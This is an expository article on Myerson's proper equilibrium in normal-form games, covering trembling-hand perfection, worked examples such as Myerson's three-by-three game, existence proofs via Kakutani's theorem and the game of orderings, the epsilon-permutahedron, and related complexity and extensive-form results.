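# Proper Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games: Myerson's Refinement and the Complexity of Computing It

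## Games, Nash equilibria and trembling hands

A proper equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that survives rare mistakes by the players, provided that mistakes that reduce a player's payoff more are much rarer than those that reduce it less. The concept is a refinement, a rule that keeps some Nash equilibria of a game and discards others. Myerson (1978) introduced it in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept* as a tightening of "trembling-hand perfect" equilibrium, a refinement that Reinhard Selten had proposed three years before. Every proper equilibrium is perfect, and every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Myerson gave an example of a game in which some Nash equilibria are not perfect and some perfect equilibria are not proper.

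### Payoff tables and Nash equilibrium

A normal-form game (also called a strategic-form game) has a finite number of players, each with a finite list of pure strategies. The players choose simultaneously and independently. A table gives every player's payoff for each combination of pure strategies, with one entry per combination. The table has four entries for two players with two strategies each, and a thousand for three players with ten strategies each.

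The payoffs stand for everything the players care about, which may include more than money. Mailath (2023), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior*, makes this point about laboratory experiments. A subject who gives up cash out of fairness has not refuted game theory, because the sums the experimenter offered were not that subject's true payoffs.

In some games no choice of pure strategies is stable. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin; one player wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ, so whoever has lost would always rather have shown the other side. Game theory therefore allows mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, and it is fully mixed if it gives every one of them positive probability. A profile is a list of strategies, one per player. To get a player's expected payoff from a profile *x*,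 multiply each table entry by the probability that the players land on it, and add up:

$$U_i(x) = \sum_{(s_1,\dots,s_n)} x_1(s_1)\cdots x_n(s_n)\; u_i(s_1,\dots,s_n)$$

Here $u_i$ is player *i*'s entry in the table, and $x_j(s_j)$ is the probability that player *j* plays $s_j$. The probabilities multiply because the players randomise independently. This independence matters a good deal once there are three players.

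A best reply is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. To check whether a profile is an equilibrium, we only need to consider deviations to pure strategies, because the payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of its pure strategies and cannot exceed the highest of them. For the same reason, any pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability in equilibrium must be a best reply. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players show each side half the time.

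John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. The standard proof, which van Damme (2002) presents in *Strategic Equilibrium*, applies a fixed-point theorem to the map that sends each profile to the best replies against it.

In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) give one argument for caring about Nash equilibria. Suppose everybody knows the established way of playing a game. If it is not a Nash equilibrium, it defeats itself, because somebody who expects the others to follow it does better by departing from it. Refinements start from the fact that this is a fairly weak test. It requires only that nobody gains by departing, so a profile can pass even if a player would lose nothing by departing.

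### Dominated strategies

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. In Mailath's example, two partners each choose to work or shirk. Each gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one works, the worker gets −1 and the shirker gets 3. Shirking yields 3 instead of 2 against a partner who works, and 0 instead of −1 against one who shirks, so it strictly dominates working. A strictly dominated strategy is never a best reply, so it never appears in a Nash equilibrium.

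One strategy weakly dominates another if its payoff is at least as high against every combination of the other players' strategies and strictly higher against at least one. A strategy is undominated if no strategy weakly dominates it.

A mixture can dominate a pure strategy that no single pure strategy dominates. A mixture can also be dominated even if none of the pure strategies in it is, so dominance has to be checked for the mixture as a whole. In one of Mailath's exercises, a player has three strategies, with payoffs of 5, 2 and 0 if the opponent goes left and 0, 4 and 5 if the opponent goes right. The first is the best reply to left and the third is the best reply to right, so neither is dominated. But mixing them equally yields 2.5 against either move, while playing the first with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4 yields 2.75 against left and 3 against right.

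Weakly dominated strategies, unlike strictly dominated ones, can turn up in a Nash equilibrium. About the smallest game in which this happens has two players who both get 1 if they land on (top, left), and nothing otherwise:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's. (Top, left) is an equilibrium. So is (bottom, right), because if the column player is certain to play right, the row player gets 0 from either row and has no reason to switch, and the same is true for the column player. There are no others, since top is the only best reply whenever the column player plays left with positive probability.

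Few people would expect two sensible players to end up at (bottom, right). Top weakly dominates bottom and left weakly dominates right, so each player is using a strategy that can only do harm, and that is a best reply only if the other player is certain not to deviate. Suppose the column player means to play right but slips and plays left one time in a thousand. Top then earns the row player 0.001 on average and bottom earns 0, and top stays better for any chance of a slip above zero, however small. At (top, left), small trembles don't change the best replies. If the column player means to play left but slips to right one time in a hundred, top earns 0.99 on average and bottom earns 0.

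### Selten's perfect equilibrium

The refinement that formalizes this observation came from work on extensive-form games. An extensive-form game is a tree of moves that records who moves at each point and what that player knows at the time. Treating each complete plan for the tree as one pure strategy converts the tree into a payoff table.

In a game tree, a Nash equilibrium can prescribe absurd behaviour at points that play never reaches, because such behaviour does not reduce the player's payoff. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, judged that his earlier remedy had not removed all of these difficulties and proposed a stronger one. As van Damme describes it, Selten treated complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality. Players occasionally make mistakes in a moment of insanity, and every mistake has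 some chance of happening, so play can reach every part of the tree. An equilibrium is acceptable if it is the limit of such play as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero. Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, call trembling hand perfect equilibrium arguably the most important refinement of Nash equilibrium for games in strategic form. Selten shared the Nobel prize in economics with Nash and John Harsanyi partly for this work.

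The same idea works directly on a payoff table, and this is the version that Myerson took up. (The two versions can disagree. Van Damme gives one tree with an equilibrium that is perfect in the tree but not in its table, and another where the reverse holds. "Perfect equilibrium", without further label, refers to the table.)

Perfect equilibrium can be defined using Myerson's notion of an ε-perfect equilibrium. For a small number ε > 0, this is a fully mixed profile in which every pure strategy that is not a best reply to the other players' strategies has probability at most ε. A profile *x* is a perfect equilibrium if there are positive numbers ε₁, ε₂, ... converging to 0, and an ε-perfect equilibrium for each of them, such that these equilibria converge to *x*.

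An ε-perfect equilibrium is usually not a Nash equilibrium, because players put a little weight on strategies that are not best replies. However, they determine their best replies by taking the other players' trembles into account. In the two-by-two game, top is the only best reply to every fully mixed column strategy, so bottom has probability at most ε in an ε-perfect equilibrium, and by symmetry so does right. The ε-perfect equilibria therefore converge to (top, left) as ε shrinks to zero, which makes (top, left) the only perfect equilibrium.

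Selten's own definition uses minimum probabilities rather than ε-perfect equilibria. Each pure strategy has a small positive minimum probability, and players can choose any mixed strategy that respects these minimums. In a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game, every pure strategy that is not a best reply is played with exactly its minimum probability, because any extra weight on it would lower the player's expected payoff. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of such equilibria as all the minimums go to 0.

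Mailath proves that the two definitions are equivalent by way of a third, which is often the easiest to work with. Under the third definition, *x* is perfect if some sequence of fully mixed profiles converges to *x* and each player's strategy in *x* is a best reply to every profile in the sequence.

1. An equilibrium of the game with forced minimums is an ε-perfect equilibrium, with ε equal to the largest minimum.
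2. Take a sequence of ε-perfect equilibria converging to *x*. A pure strategy with positive probability in *x* must, from some point in the sequence on, have probability above ε, and hence be a best reply to the trembling profile. So *x* meets the third formulation.
3. Take a sequence as in the third formulation. For strategies that *x* does not use, set the minimum equal to their probability in the *k*-th profile; for strategies that *x* does use, set it to 1/*k*. Anything that is not a best reply to the *k*-th profile is a strategy *x* does not use, so it is already at its minimum. For large *k*, then, the *k*-th profile is an equilibrium of the game with these forced minimums.

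The third formulation also shows why a perfect equilibrium is always a Nash equilibrium. Expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so a strategy that is a best reply to every profile in the sequence is also a best reply to the limit.

Every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium. For any choice of forced minimums, the restricted game has a Nash equilibrium by the same fixed-point argument that proves Nash's theorem. A sequence of minimums shrinking to 0 therefore gives a sequence of equilibria. The set of mixed profiles is closed and bounded, so some subsequence converges, and its limit is perfect by definition.

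### Two players and three

No perfect equilibrium contains a weakly dominated strategy. When opponents play fully mixed strategies, every combination of their pure strategies has positive probability. In at least one of these combinations, the dominating strategy gives a strictly higher payoff, so the dominated strategy is never a best reply. In two-player games the converse also holds, so a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated.

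The converse is proved with linear programming, the maximisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. To test whether a strategy of the row player is dominated, we consider the mixtures that earn at least as much in every column and maximise the total surplus over all columns. The strategy is undominated exactly when the maximum surplus is zero. This linear program has a companion, called its dual, with the same optimal value. When that value is zero, a solution of the dual gives each column a positive weight such that no row earns more than the tested strategy against those weights. The weights can be scaled to sum to 1, which makes them a fully mixed strategy of the column player to which the tested strategy is a best reply.

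The tested strategy is also a best reply to the column player's equilibrium strategy. With only one opponent, payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the tested strategy remains a best reply to any mixture of the equilibrium strategy and the fully mixed one. We can give the equilibrium strategy weight 1 − δ and the fully mixed strategy weight δ, and do the same with the players swapped. As δ goes to 0, these mixtures form a sequence that meets the condition in the third formulation.

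With three players the argument breaks down. Van Damme notes that an undominated strategy is in general a best reply only to some fully mixed *correlated* strategy of the opponents, in which their choices may depend on each other, whereas the definition of perfect equilibrium lets them tremble only independently. A three-player game from Mailath's problems makes the difference visible. Players 2 and 3 each have a good strategy, which always pays them 1, and a bad strategy, which always pays them 0. Player 1 chooses between T and B, with these payoffs:

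| | both play good | only player 2 slips | only player 3 slips | both slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The profile in which player 1 plays B and the others play their good strategies is a Nash equilibrium. B is also undominated, since it is strictly better than T when both opponents slip. But if each opponent slips independently with probability 0.01, T fails only when both slip and has an expected payoff of 0.9999, while B fails when exactly one slips and has an expected payoff of 0.9802. If they slip independently with probabilities *p* and *q*, T's expected payoff exceeds B's by *p* + *q* − 3*pq*, which is positive whenever both probabilities are below two thirds. No sequence of vanishing independent trembles can therefore justify B, so the equilibrium is not perfect, although B would be the better choice if the two opponents always slipped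 together.

In *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard*, Miltersen (2008) notes that linear programming can quickly check whether an equilibrium of a two-player game is perfect, but proves that the same question is NP-hard for three players. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the three-player question.

### Some trembles, not all

The definition asks for one sequence of trembles that supports the equilibrium. To demand support from every sequence would be too much, as another of Mailath's games shows. The table gives the row player's payoffs only:

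| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The column player gets 5 from L whatever the row player does and never more than 3 from any other column, so the column player always plays L in equilibrium. Against L, the row player is indifferent between T and B, and the column player's trembles break the tie. If M has probability 0.01 and R has 0.001, T earns 1.009 and B earns 0.992. If the two probabilities are swapped, T earns 0.991 and B earns 1.019. T is better when M is more than 1.5 times as likely as R, and B is better when M is less likely than that, so no equilibrium of this game survives every tremble.

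All of them are perfect, though, since each remains optimal under some tremble. Selten's definition only limits how large a mistake's probability may be. Myerson's proper equilibrium also restricts how the probabilities of different mistakes compare.

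## Myerson's proper equilibrium: definition, example and existence

Myerson's condition compares a player's pure strategies two at a time. If one of the two earns strictly less than the other against the opponents' play, the player may use it at most ε times as often. Hansen and Lund, in *Computational Complexity of Proper Equilibrium*, state it as follows. For a number ε > 0, a profile *x* is an ε-proper equilibrium if it is fully mixed and satisfies

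$$U_i(x_{-i};k) < U_i(x_{-i};\ell)\;\Longrightarrow\; x_i(k)\le \varepsilon\, x_i(\ell)$$

for every player *i* and every two pure strategies *k* and ℓ of that player. Here $(x_{-i};k)$ is the profile in which player *i* plays *k* for certain and everybody else plays as in *x*. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such profiles: *x* is proper if there are positive numbers ε₁, ε₂, ... converging to 0, and an ε-proper equilibrium for each of them, such that these equilibria converge to *x*.

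An ε-perfect equilibrium, by contrast, only limits the probability of each mistake to at most ε. Suppose a player's three strategies earn 10, 9 and 0 against the opponents' trembling play, and ε is 0.01. The ε-perfect condition allows the second and third strategies any probabilities up to 0.01, so the player could make the mistake that loses 10 a hundred times as often as the one that loses 1. Under the ε-proper condition, the second strategy has at most a hundredth of the first one's probability and the third has at most a hundredth of the second one's, so the third has probability at most 0.0001. If all of a player's strategies earn different amounts, the *j*-th best has probability at most $\varepsilon^{j-1}$.

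In *Lecture 4*, Weibull (2015) motivates the condition by saying that people seem less likely to make mistakes that reduce their payoff more, and that others seem to be aware of this. But the condition uses only the order of the payoffs. If the three strategies earned 10, 9.99 and 9.98, the limits on their probabilities would be the same. Strategies with equal payoffs can have any probabilities relative to each other. The condition also doesn't compare one player's mistakes with another's, and its only lower limit on a mistake's probability is that it must be above zero.

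### How proper equilibria relate to perfect ones

Every ε-proper equilibrium is also ε-perfect. If *k* is not a best reply and ℓ is, then the probability of *k* is at most ε times that of ℓ, and therefore at most ε. Proper equilibria are therefore perfect, so they are Nash equilibria in which no player uses a weakly dominated strategy.

Ranking mistakes adds almost nothing for a player with only two pure strategies, because there is only one mistake to make. If the worse strategy has probability at most ε, the better one has probability at least 1 − ε, so the ratio between them is at most ε/(1 − ε), which goes to 0 as ε does. Perfect and proper equilibria are therefore the same in games where every player has two strategies, and they can differ only if some player has at least three.

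A fully mixed Nash equilibrium is always proper. Each player's pure strategies all earn the same payoff in it, so none is worse than another, and the equilibrium is itself ε-proper for every ε.

Under proper equilibrium, the row player's choice can depend on how much the column player would lose by playing columns that neither expects to be played. Mailath's game with columns L, M and R, whose equilibria are all perfect, is an example. The column player always plays L in equilibrium, and the row player prefers T to B when M is more than 1.5 times as likely as R. If the column player gets 3 from M and 1 from R, whatever the row player does, then R has at most ε times the probability of M. T is therefore strictly better than B for any ε below 2/3, and (T, L) is the only proper equilibrium. If the column player gets 1 from M and 3 from R, only (B, L) is proper. If M and R give the column player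 the same payoff, the column player can tremble between them in any proportion, and all the equilibria are proper.

### Myerson's three-by-three game

Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory Lecture 4*, reproduces the game that Myerson used to separate the three concepts. The two players have the same payoffs in every cell:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
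| **3** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

The game has three Nash equilibria in pure strategies, (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3). Against an opponent who plays 1, the three strategies earn 1, 0 and −9, so 1 is the only best reply. Against 2 they earn 0, 0 and −7, so 2 is a best reply, tied with 1. Against 3 they earn −9, −7 and −7, so 3 is a best reply, tied with 2.

To find the others, if there are any, let the opponent play the three strategies with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. The expected payoffs are

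$$V_1 = a-9c,\qquad V_2=-7c,\qquad V_3=-7-2a$$

and $V_2-V_3 = 7(1-c)+2a$, which is positive unless *c* = 1. So a player uses strategy 3 only if the opponent is certain to use it, and if either player uses it at all, both play it for certain. In any other equilibrium both players use only 1 and 2. With *c* = 0, strategy 1 earns *a* and strategy 2 earns 0, and the only possibilities are (1, 1) and (2, 2). There are no mixed equilibria.

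(3, 3) is not perfect, since strategy 2 weakly dominates strategy 3. Strategy 2 earns 0 instead of −9 against strategy 1 and 0 instead of −7 against strategy 2, and both earn −7 against strategy 3. (1, 1) is perfect because each player loses by switching, so strategy 1 remains the best reply when the other player's trembles are small enough.

(2, 2) is perfect too. Let both players use the probabilities (ε, 1 − 2ε, ε). The expected payoffs become

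$$V_1=-8\varepsilon,\qquad V_2=-7\varepsilon,\qquad V_3=-7-2\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.01, these are −0.08, −0.07 and −7.02. Strategy 2 is the only best reply and each of the others has probability ε, so the profile is ε-perfect. As ε goes to 0, the profile converges to (2, 2).

The equilibrium depends on these trembles making a slip from 2 to 3 as likely as a slip from 2 to 1, even though, when ε is 0.01, the first lowers the player's payoff by about 7 and the second by only 0.01. If the opponent plays 1 with probability $a$ and 3 with probability $c$, the expected payoffs of strategies 1 and 2 differ by $V_1-V_2=a-2c$, so strategy 2 is at least as good as strategy 1 only if the opponent plays 3 at least half as often as 1. Properness rules this out when ε is below 1/2, and it follows in a few steps that (1, 1) is the only proper equilibrium.

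1. Strategy 3 earns less than strategy 2 against every fully mixed opponent. Both players therefore give 3 at most ε times the probability of 2, and so a probability of at most ε.
2. The difference $V_1-V_3$ is $7+3a-9c$. With *c* at most ε, and ε below 1/2, this is positive. So strategy 3 also earns less than strategy 1, and both players give 3 at most ε times the probability of 1.
3. Since *c* is at most ε*a*, the difference $a-2c$ is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)a$, which is positive. Strategy 1 is strictly better than strategy 2, and both players give 2 at most ε times the probability of 1.

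Each player then plays strategy 1 with probability at least $1/(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)$. This bound goes to 1 as ε goes to 0, so every sequence of ε-proper equilibria with ε going to 0 converges to (1, 1).

To construct a sequence of ε-proper profiles, let both players use probabilities proportional to (1, ε, ε²). With ε = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.901, 0.090 and 0.009, and the expected payoffs of the three strategies are about 0.82, −0.06 and −8.80. The strategies therefore rank in the order 1, 2, 3, and each has exactly ε times the probability of the one before, which satisfies the condition. $V_1$ exceeds $V_2$ when 2ε² < 1, so the profile is ε-proper for every ε below about 0.707.

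### What a useless strategy can do

Removing strategy 3 for both players leaves the two-by-two game of (top, left) and (bottom, right), where (bottom, right) is not perfect. So adding a strategy that neither player has any reason to use makes the equilibrium (2, 2) perfect in Selten's sense. Strategy 3 is only weakly dominated, because it ties with 2 when the opponent plays 3, but (2, 2) would be perfect even without the tie. If both players got −8 instead of −7 at (3, 3), strategy 3 would be strictly dominated and the same trembles would still support (2, 2).

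Weibull credits Myerson with the general observation that adding a strictly dominated strategy can make an imperfect equilibrium perfect, and calls this arguably undesirable. Weibull illustrates it with a monopolist, who chooses a row, and a firm that may enter the market, which chooses a column. The last column, D, is a "dumb" strategy added to the usual version of the game:

| | enter | stay out | D |
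|---|---|---|---|
| **fight** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **yield** | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |

Without D, yielding weakly dominates fighting, so (yield, enter) is the only perfect equilibrium. This rules out the equilibrium (fight, stay out), in which the monopolist's threat keeps the other firm away. D is strictly dominated, because staying out always pays the firm 1 and D always pays it a negative amount, but D is the only column against which fighting is better than yielding. Suppose the firm stays out with probability 0.96, plays D with probability 0.03 and enters with probability 0.01. Fighting then earns the monopolist 2.94 and yielding earns 2.93. If the monopolist yields by mistake with probability 0.03, the firm gets 1 from staying out, 0.06 from entering and −1.97 from D. Fighting and staying out are both best replies, so adding D makes (fight, stay out) perfect.

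The ε-proper condition rules out that profile, because the firm makes a mistake that lowers its payoff by 2.97 three times as often as one that lowers it by 0.94. Entering gives the firm a higher payoff than D whether the monopolist fights or yields, so D has at most ε times the probability of entry. The monopolist's gain from yielding rather than fighting is twice the probability of entry minus the probability of D, which is positive for small ε. The monopolist therefore yields almost always, the firm does better by entering, and (yield, enter) is the only proper equilibrium, whether or not the game includes D.

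### Myerson's proof that a proper equilibrium exists

Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium. Selten's existence argument doesn't carry over directly, because it fixes minimum probabilities in advance and has the players maximize their payoffs subject to them. For proper equilibrium, the permitted probabilities depend on how the strategies rank, the ranking depends on the players' trembles, and the trembles must respect the permitted probabilities.

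Myerson dealt with this circularity using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem concerns a rule *F* that assigns to each point *x* of a closed, bounded, convex set a nonempty convex subset *F*(*x*) of the same set. The rule has a closed graph if, whenever $x^n$ converges to *x*, $y^n$ converges to *y*, and every $y^n$ belongs to $F(x^n)$, the limit *y* belongs to *F*(*x*). If *F* has a closed graph, then some point *x* belongs to *F*(*x*).

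1. **Set a floor.** Fix ε between 0 and 1, and require a player with *m* pure strategies to give each of them probability at least $\varepsilon^m/m$. The profiles that respect these floors form a closed, bounded, convex set.
2. **Define the rule.** For a profile *x* in this set, let *F*(*x*) contain every profile *y* in the set that ranks mistakes correctly according to the payoffs at *x*. That is, $y_i(k)\le\varepsilon\,y_i(\ell)$ whenever *k* earns player *i* strictly less than ℓ against *x*. With *x* fixed, these are linear inequalities in *y*, so *F*(*x*) is convex.
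3. **Show that *F*(*x*) is never empty.** For each strategy *k*, count the player's strategies that earn strictly more than *k* against *x*, and call the number *r*(*k*). Give *k* the weight $\varepsilon^{r(k)}$ and scale the weights to sum to 1. If *k* earns less than ℓ, then ℓ and everything better than ℓ count against *k*, so *r*(*k*) is at least *r*(ℓ) + 1 and *k* gets at most ε times the probability of ℓ. No strategy has more than *m* − 1 others above it, and the weights add up to at most *m* before scaling. Every probability is therefore at least $\varepsilon^{m-1}/m$, which is above the floor.
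4. **Check the closed graph.** Suppose that *k* earns strictly less than ℓ at the limit *x*. Payoffs are continuous, so *k* also earns strictly less at $x^n$ for every large *n*. The inequality $y^n_i(k)\le\varepsilon\,y^n_i(\ell)$ then holds for those *n*, and it survives in the limit.
5. **Apply the theorem.** Some profile *x* belongs to *F*(*x*). It ranks mistakes correctly according to its own payoffs, and the floor makes it fully mixed, so it is ε-proper.
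6. **Let ε shrink.** Take one such profile for each number in a sequence converging to 0. As in the proof for perfect equilibria, some subsequence converges, and its limit is a proper equilibrium.

The proof fails without the floor. If players could give strategies probability zero, (3, 3) in Myerson's game would be a fixed point. Against 3, strategy 1 earns less than the other two, so the rule would require only that the probability of 1 be at most ε times the probability of 2 and at most ε times the probability of 3. A player who always plays 3 meets both conditions, because 1 and 2 then have probability zero.

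Step 4 relies on the definition restricting two strategies only when their payoffs differ. When the payoffs become equal, the restriction disappears and *F*(*x*) can suddenly become larger, which Kakutani's theorem allows. Hansen and Lund later proved existence from Brouwer's theorem, which applies to ordinary continuous functions.

### A game of orderings

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens gave a different construction in 1986 that needs no fixed-point theorem beyond Nash's. Each player chooses an ordering of their pure strategies, which sets the probabilities with which they play those strategies in the original game. The first has probability proportional to 1, the second to ε, the third to ε², and so on down to $\varepsilon^{m-1}$ for the last of $m$ strategies. Each player receives their expected payoff from the original game under these probabilities.

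A player with *m* strategies has *m*! orderings, so the new game is finite. By Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, in which players may randomise over orderings. Averaging the probabilities over the orderings a player uses gives a fully mixed strategy in the original game. The resulting profile is ε-proper, which can be proved by swapping two strategies in an ordering.

Let $v_k$ and $v_\ell$ be the payoffs that *k* and ℓ earn against the other players' averaged strategies, and suppose that $v_k<v_\ell$. Consider an ordering that puts *k* ahead of ℓ, so that *k* has weight $\varepsilon^s$ and ℓ has the smaller weight $\varepsilon^t$, with *s* < *t*. If the player swaps the two and leaves the rest of the ordering alone, the expected payoff rises by

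$$\frac{(\varepsilon^s-\varepsilon^t)(v_\ell-v_k)}{1+\varepsilon+\dots+\varepsilon^{m-1}}>0$$

An ordering with *k* ahead of ℓ is therefore never a best reply, and the player doesn't use it in equilibrium. Every ordering the player uses has ℓ ahead of *k* by at least one place, and so gives *k* at most ε times the probability of ℓ. Averaging over these orderings preserves this bound, so the profile is ε-proper. Letting ε shrink to 0 gives a proper equilibrium as before.

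In Myerson's game each player has six orderings. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the opponent tries to keep play at (2, 2) by choosing the ordering 2, 1, 3, which gives strategies 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 0.090, 0.901 and 0.009. Strategy 1 then earns about 0.009, strategy 2 about −0.063 and strategy 3 about −7.18, so the best reply is the ordering 1, 2, 3. Once one player switches to it, the other should as well. For ε below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose 1, 2, 3, because every ε-proper equilibrium has the strategies in that strict order, by the argument above.

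### The ε-permutahedron

Randomising over orderings amounts to choosing a point from a set of mixed strategies called the ε-permutahedron. This set is the convex hull of all reorderings of (1, ε, ε², ...), scaled to sum to 1, so it consists of those *m*! vectors and all their weighted averages. The second existence proof confines each player to an ε-permutahedron and takes a Nash equilibrium of the confined game. Ganzfried (2026) works out the main properties of ε-permutahedra in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, and uses one at each decision point of a game tree.

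With two strategies there are two orderings, and the set is the line segment between the two corresponding points. Each strategy's probability lies between ε/(1 + ε) and 1/(1 + ε), or between about 0.09 and 0.91 if ε is 0.1. This is the same as forcing a minimum probability on each strategy, as Selten does, which is consistent with perfect and proper equilibria coinciding when every player has two strategies.

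With three strategies the set is a hexagon. The mixed strategies form a triangle, with a pure strategy at each corner and the even mixture in the middle. The six reorderings are the hexagon's vertices, and two lie near each corner of the triangle. With ε = 0.1, the two near strategy 1 are (0.901, 0.090, 0.009) and (0.901, 0.009, 0.090), which differ only in how they rank the other two strategies. A short edge joins them. Three long edges run parallel to the sides of the triangle, and along each of these one strategy stays at its lowest probability while the other two exchange probabilities. The short edges are ε times as long as the long ones.

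If the only restriction is that every strategy must have probability at least 0.009, the permitted strategies form a slightly smaller triangle, with a corner at (0.982, 0.009, 0.009). A player whose only best reply is strategy 1 chooses that corner, whichever of the other two strategies is worse. The hexagon also limits each probability to at most 0.901, which cuts off the triangle's corners. The player must now place another 0.081 on strategies 2 and 3, beyond their minimums, and puts all of it on the better one, which means choosing one end of the short edge where the corner was cut off. If strategies 2 and 3 tie, the player can choose any point on that edge.

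As ε goes to 0, the two points near each corner merge into it, and the hexagon fills the whole triangle. Ganzfried proves this for any number of strategies. One can approximate a mixed strategy *q* by choosing, for each pure strategy, an ordering that puts it first, then averaging the points for these orderings, weighted by the probabilities in *q*. This average lies in the permutahedron and converges to *q*, so the restriction rules out no strategy in the limit.

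The set has 24 corners with four strategies and 3,628,800 with ten, so algorithms use a much smaller description of it than a list of its corners.

The orderings also help prove a fact that Weibull states without proof: every strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best reply, is proper. If the players may use only orderings that start with their equilibrium strategy, the resulting smaller game still has an equilibrium. Swapping two of the other strategies leaves the first one in place, so by the earlier argument they are still ranked correctly. For small ε, all players play close to the strict equilibrium, so each player's first strategy earns more than any other. The profile is therefore ε-proper, and it converges to the strict equilibrium as ε goes to 0. In Myerson's game, (1, 1) is strict but (2, 2) is not.

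The game of orderings doesn't yield every proper equilibrium, however. It uses exact powers of the same ε for all players, while Myerson's definition allows rarer mistakes. The earlier three-player game, in which players 2 and 3 each have a good and a bad strategy, shows the difference if we change only player 1's payoffs. T now pays 1, or 0 if player 2 slips and plays the bad strategy, and B pays 1, or −1 if player 3 slips. In the game of orderings both opponents slip with probability *p* = ε/(1 + ε), so T earns 1 − *p*, B earns 1 − 2*p*, and player 1 chooses T. But in an ε-proper equilibrium player 2 can slip with probability *p* and player 3 with probability ε². B is then better for small ε, so the profile in which player 1 plays B and the others play their good strategies is also proper.

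## Why it is called the mother of all refinements

The phrase comes from the computer scientist Peter Bro Miltersen. In a footnote to the closing discussion of proper equilibrium in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, Etessami (2014) reports that Miltersen had in conversation called the concept "the mother of all" refinements for normal-form games. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, also credit Miltersen with the anecdotal remark that proper equilibrium is "the mother of all refinements", but they cite a different 2014 paper, on approximating perfect equilibria, that Miltersen wrote with Etessami, Hansen and Sørensen. The preprint of that paper doesn't contain the phrase, and the four call trembling-hand perfection arguably the most important refinement.

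Etessami doesn't give Miltersen's reasons for the name, and the later quotation omits the restriction to normal-form games. That restriction matters because properness does not imply one important refinement for game trees. The best argument for the name is van Damme's 1984 theorem that a proper equilibrium of a payoff table gives credible play in every game tree with that table.

### Credible play in a game tree

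An information set is a group of points in a game tree that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. A behaviour strategy specifies the probability of each action at each of the player's information sets. The results below all assume perfect recall, meaning players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

Hillas and Kohlberg compare two trees that share the following payoff table, which they take from van Damme:

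| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **top** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In a simplified version of one of these trees, player 1 first chooses whether to stay out, which ends the game, or go in. After going in, player 1 chooses top or bottom. Player 2 then chooses L or R, knowing only that player 1 went in. (Out, R) is a Nash equilibrium, since going in against R earns player 1 at most 1. But player 2 has no good reason to play R, because once in, player 1 earns more from top than from bottom whatever player 2 does, and L is the best reply to top. If player 1 expects L, player 1 can earn 4 by going in.

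Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, rules out such threats by making beliefs part of the equilibrium. It combines a behaviour strategy for each player with a belief at each information set, which assigns a probability to each point in the set. Each strategy must be optimal from every information set onwards, given the beliefs there and the other players' strategies. The beliefs must also be consistent with the strategies, which means that some sequence of fully mixed behaviour strategies converges to the equilibrium strategies and the conditional probabilities it produces converge to the beliefs. In the example, top is player 1's only optimal choice after going in, so player 2 must believe that player 1 chose top, and (Top, L) is the only sequential equilibrium of this tree. In Hillas and Kohlberg's original version, player 2 moves even if player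 1 stays out, without knowing whether player 1 did so. (Out, R) is sequential there, because player 2 believes that player 1 stayed out, in which case L and R give player 2 the same payoff.

Sequential equilibrium uses trembles only to form beliefs. In a game with simultaneous moves it adds nothing, and every Nash equilibrium is sequential. Two stronger concepts require actions to be optimal against the trembles themselves:

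- In an **extensive-form perfect equilibrium**, Selten's original concept, each action must be optimal against small trembles at all other information sets, including the player's own later ones.
- In a **quasi-perfect equilibrium**, van Damme's alternative, each action must begin a plan that is optimal against the other players' trembles, on the assumption that the player will carry out the rest of the plan without mistakes.

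Extensive-form perfect and quasi-perfect equilibrium both imply sequential equilibrium. Govindan and Wilson (2006), in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, use an example of van Damme's to show how they differ. One player can either choose between an outcome that pays both players 1 and an outcome that pays both 0, or hand the same choice to the other player. Keeping the choice and choosing well weakly dominates handing it over. But if the first player expects to slip 2% of the time and the second player 1% of the time, handing it over is worth 0.99 and keeping it is worth 0.98. Handing it over can therefore be part of an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. It can't be part of a quasi-perfect one, because there the first player ignores their own possible slips and values keeping the choice at 1.

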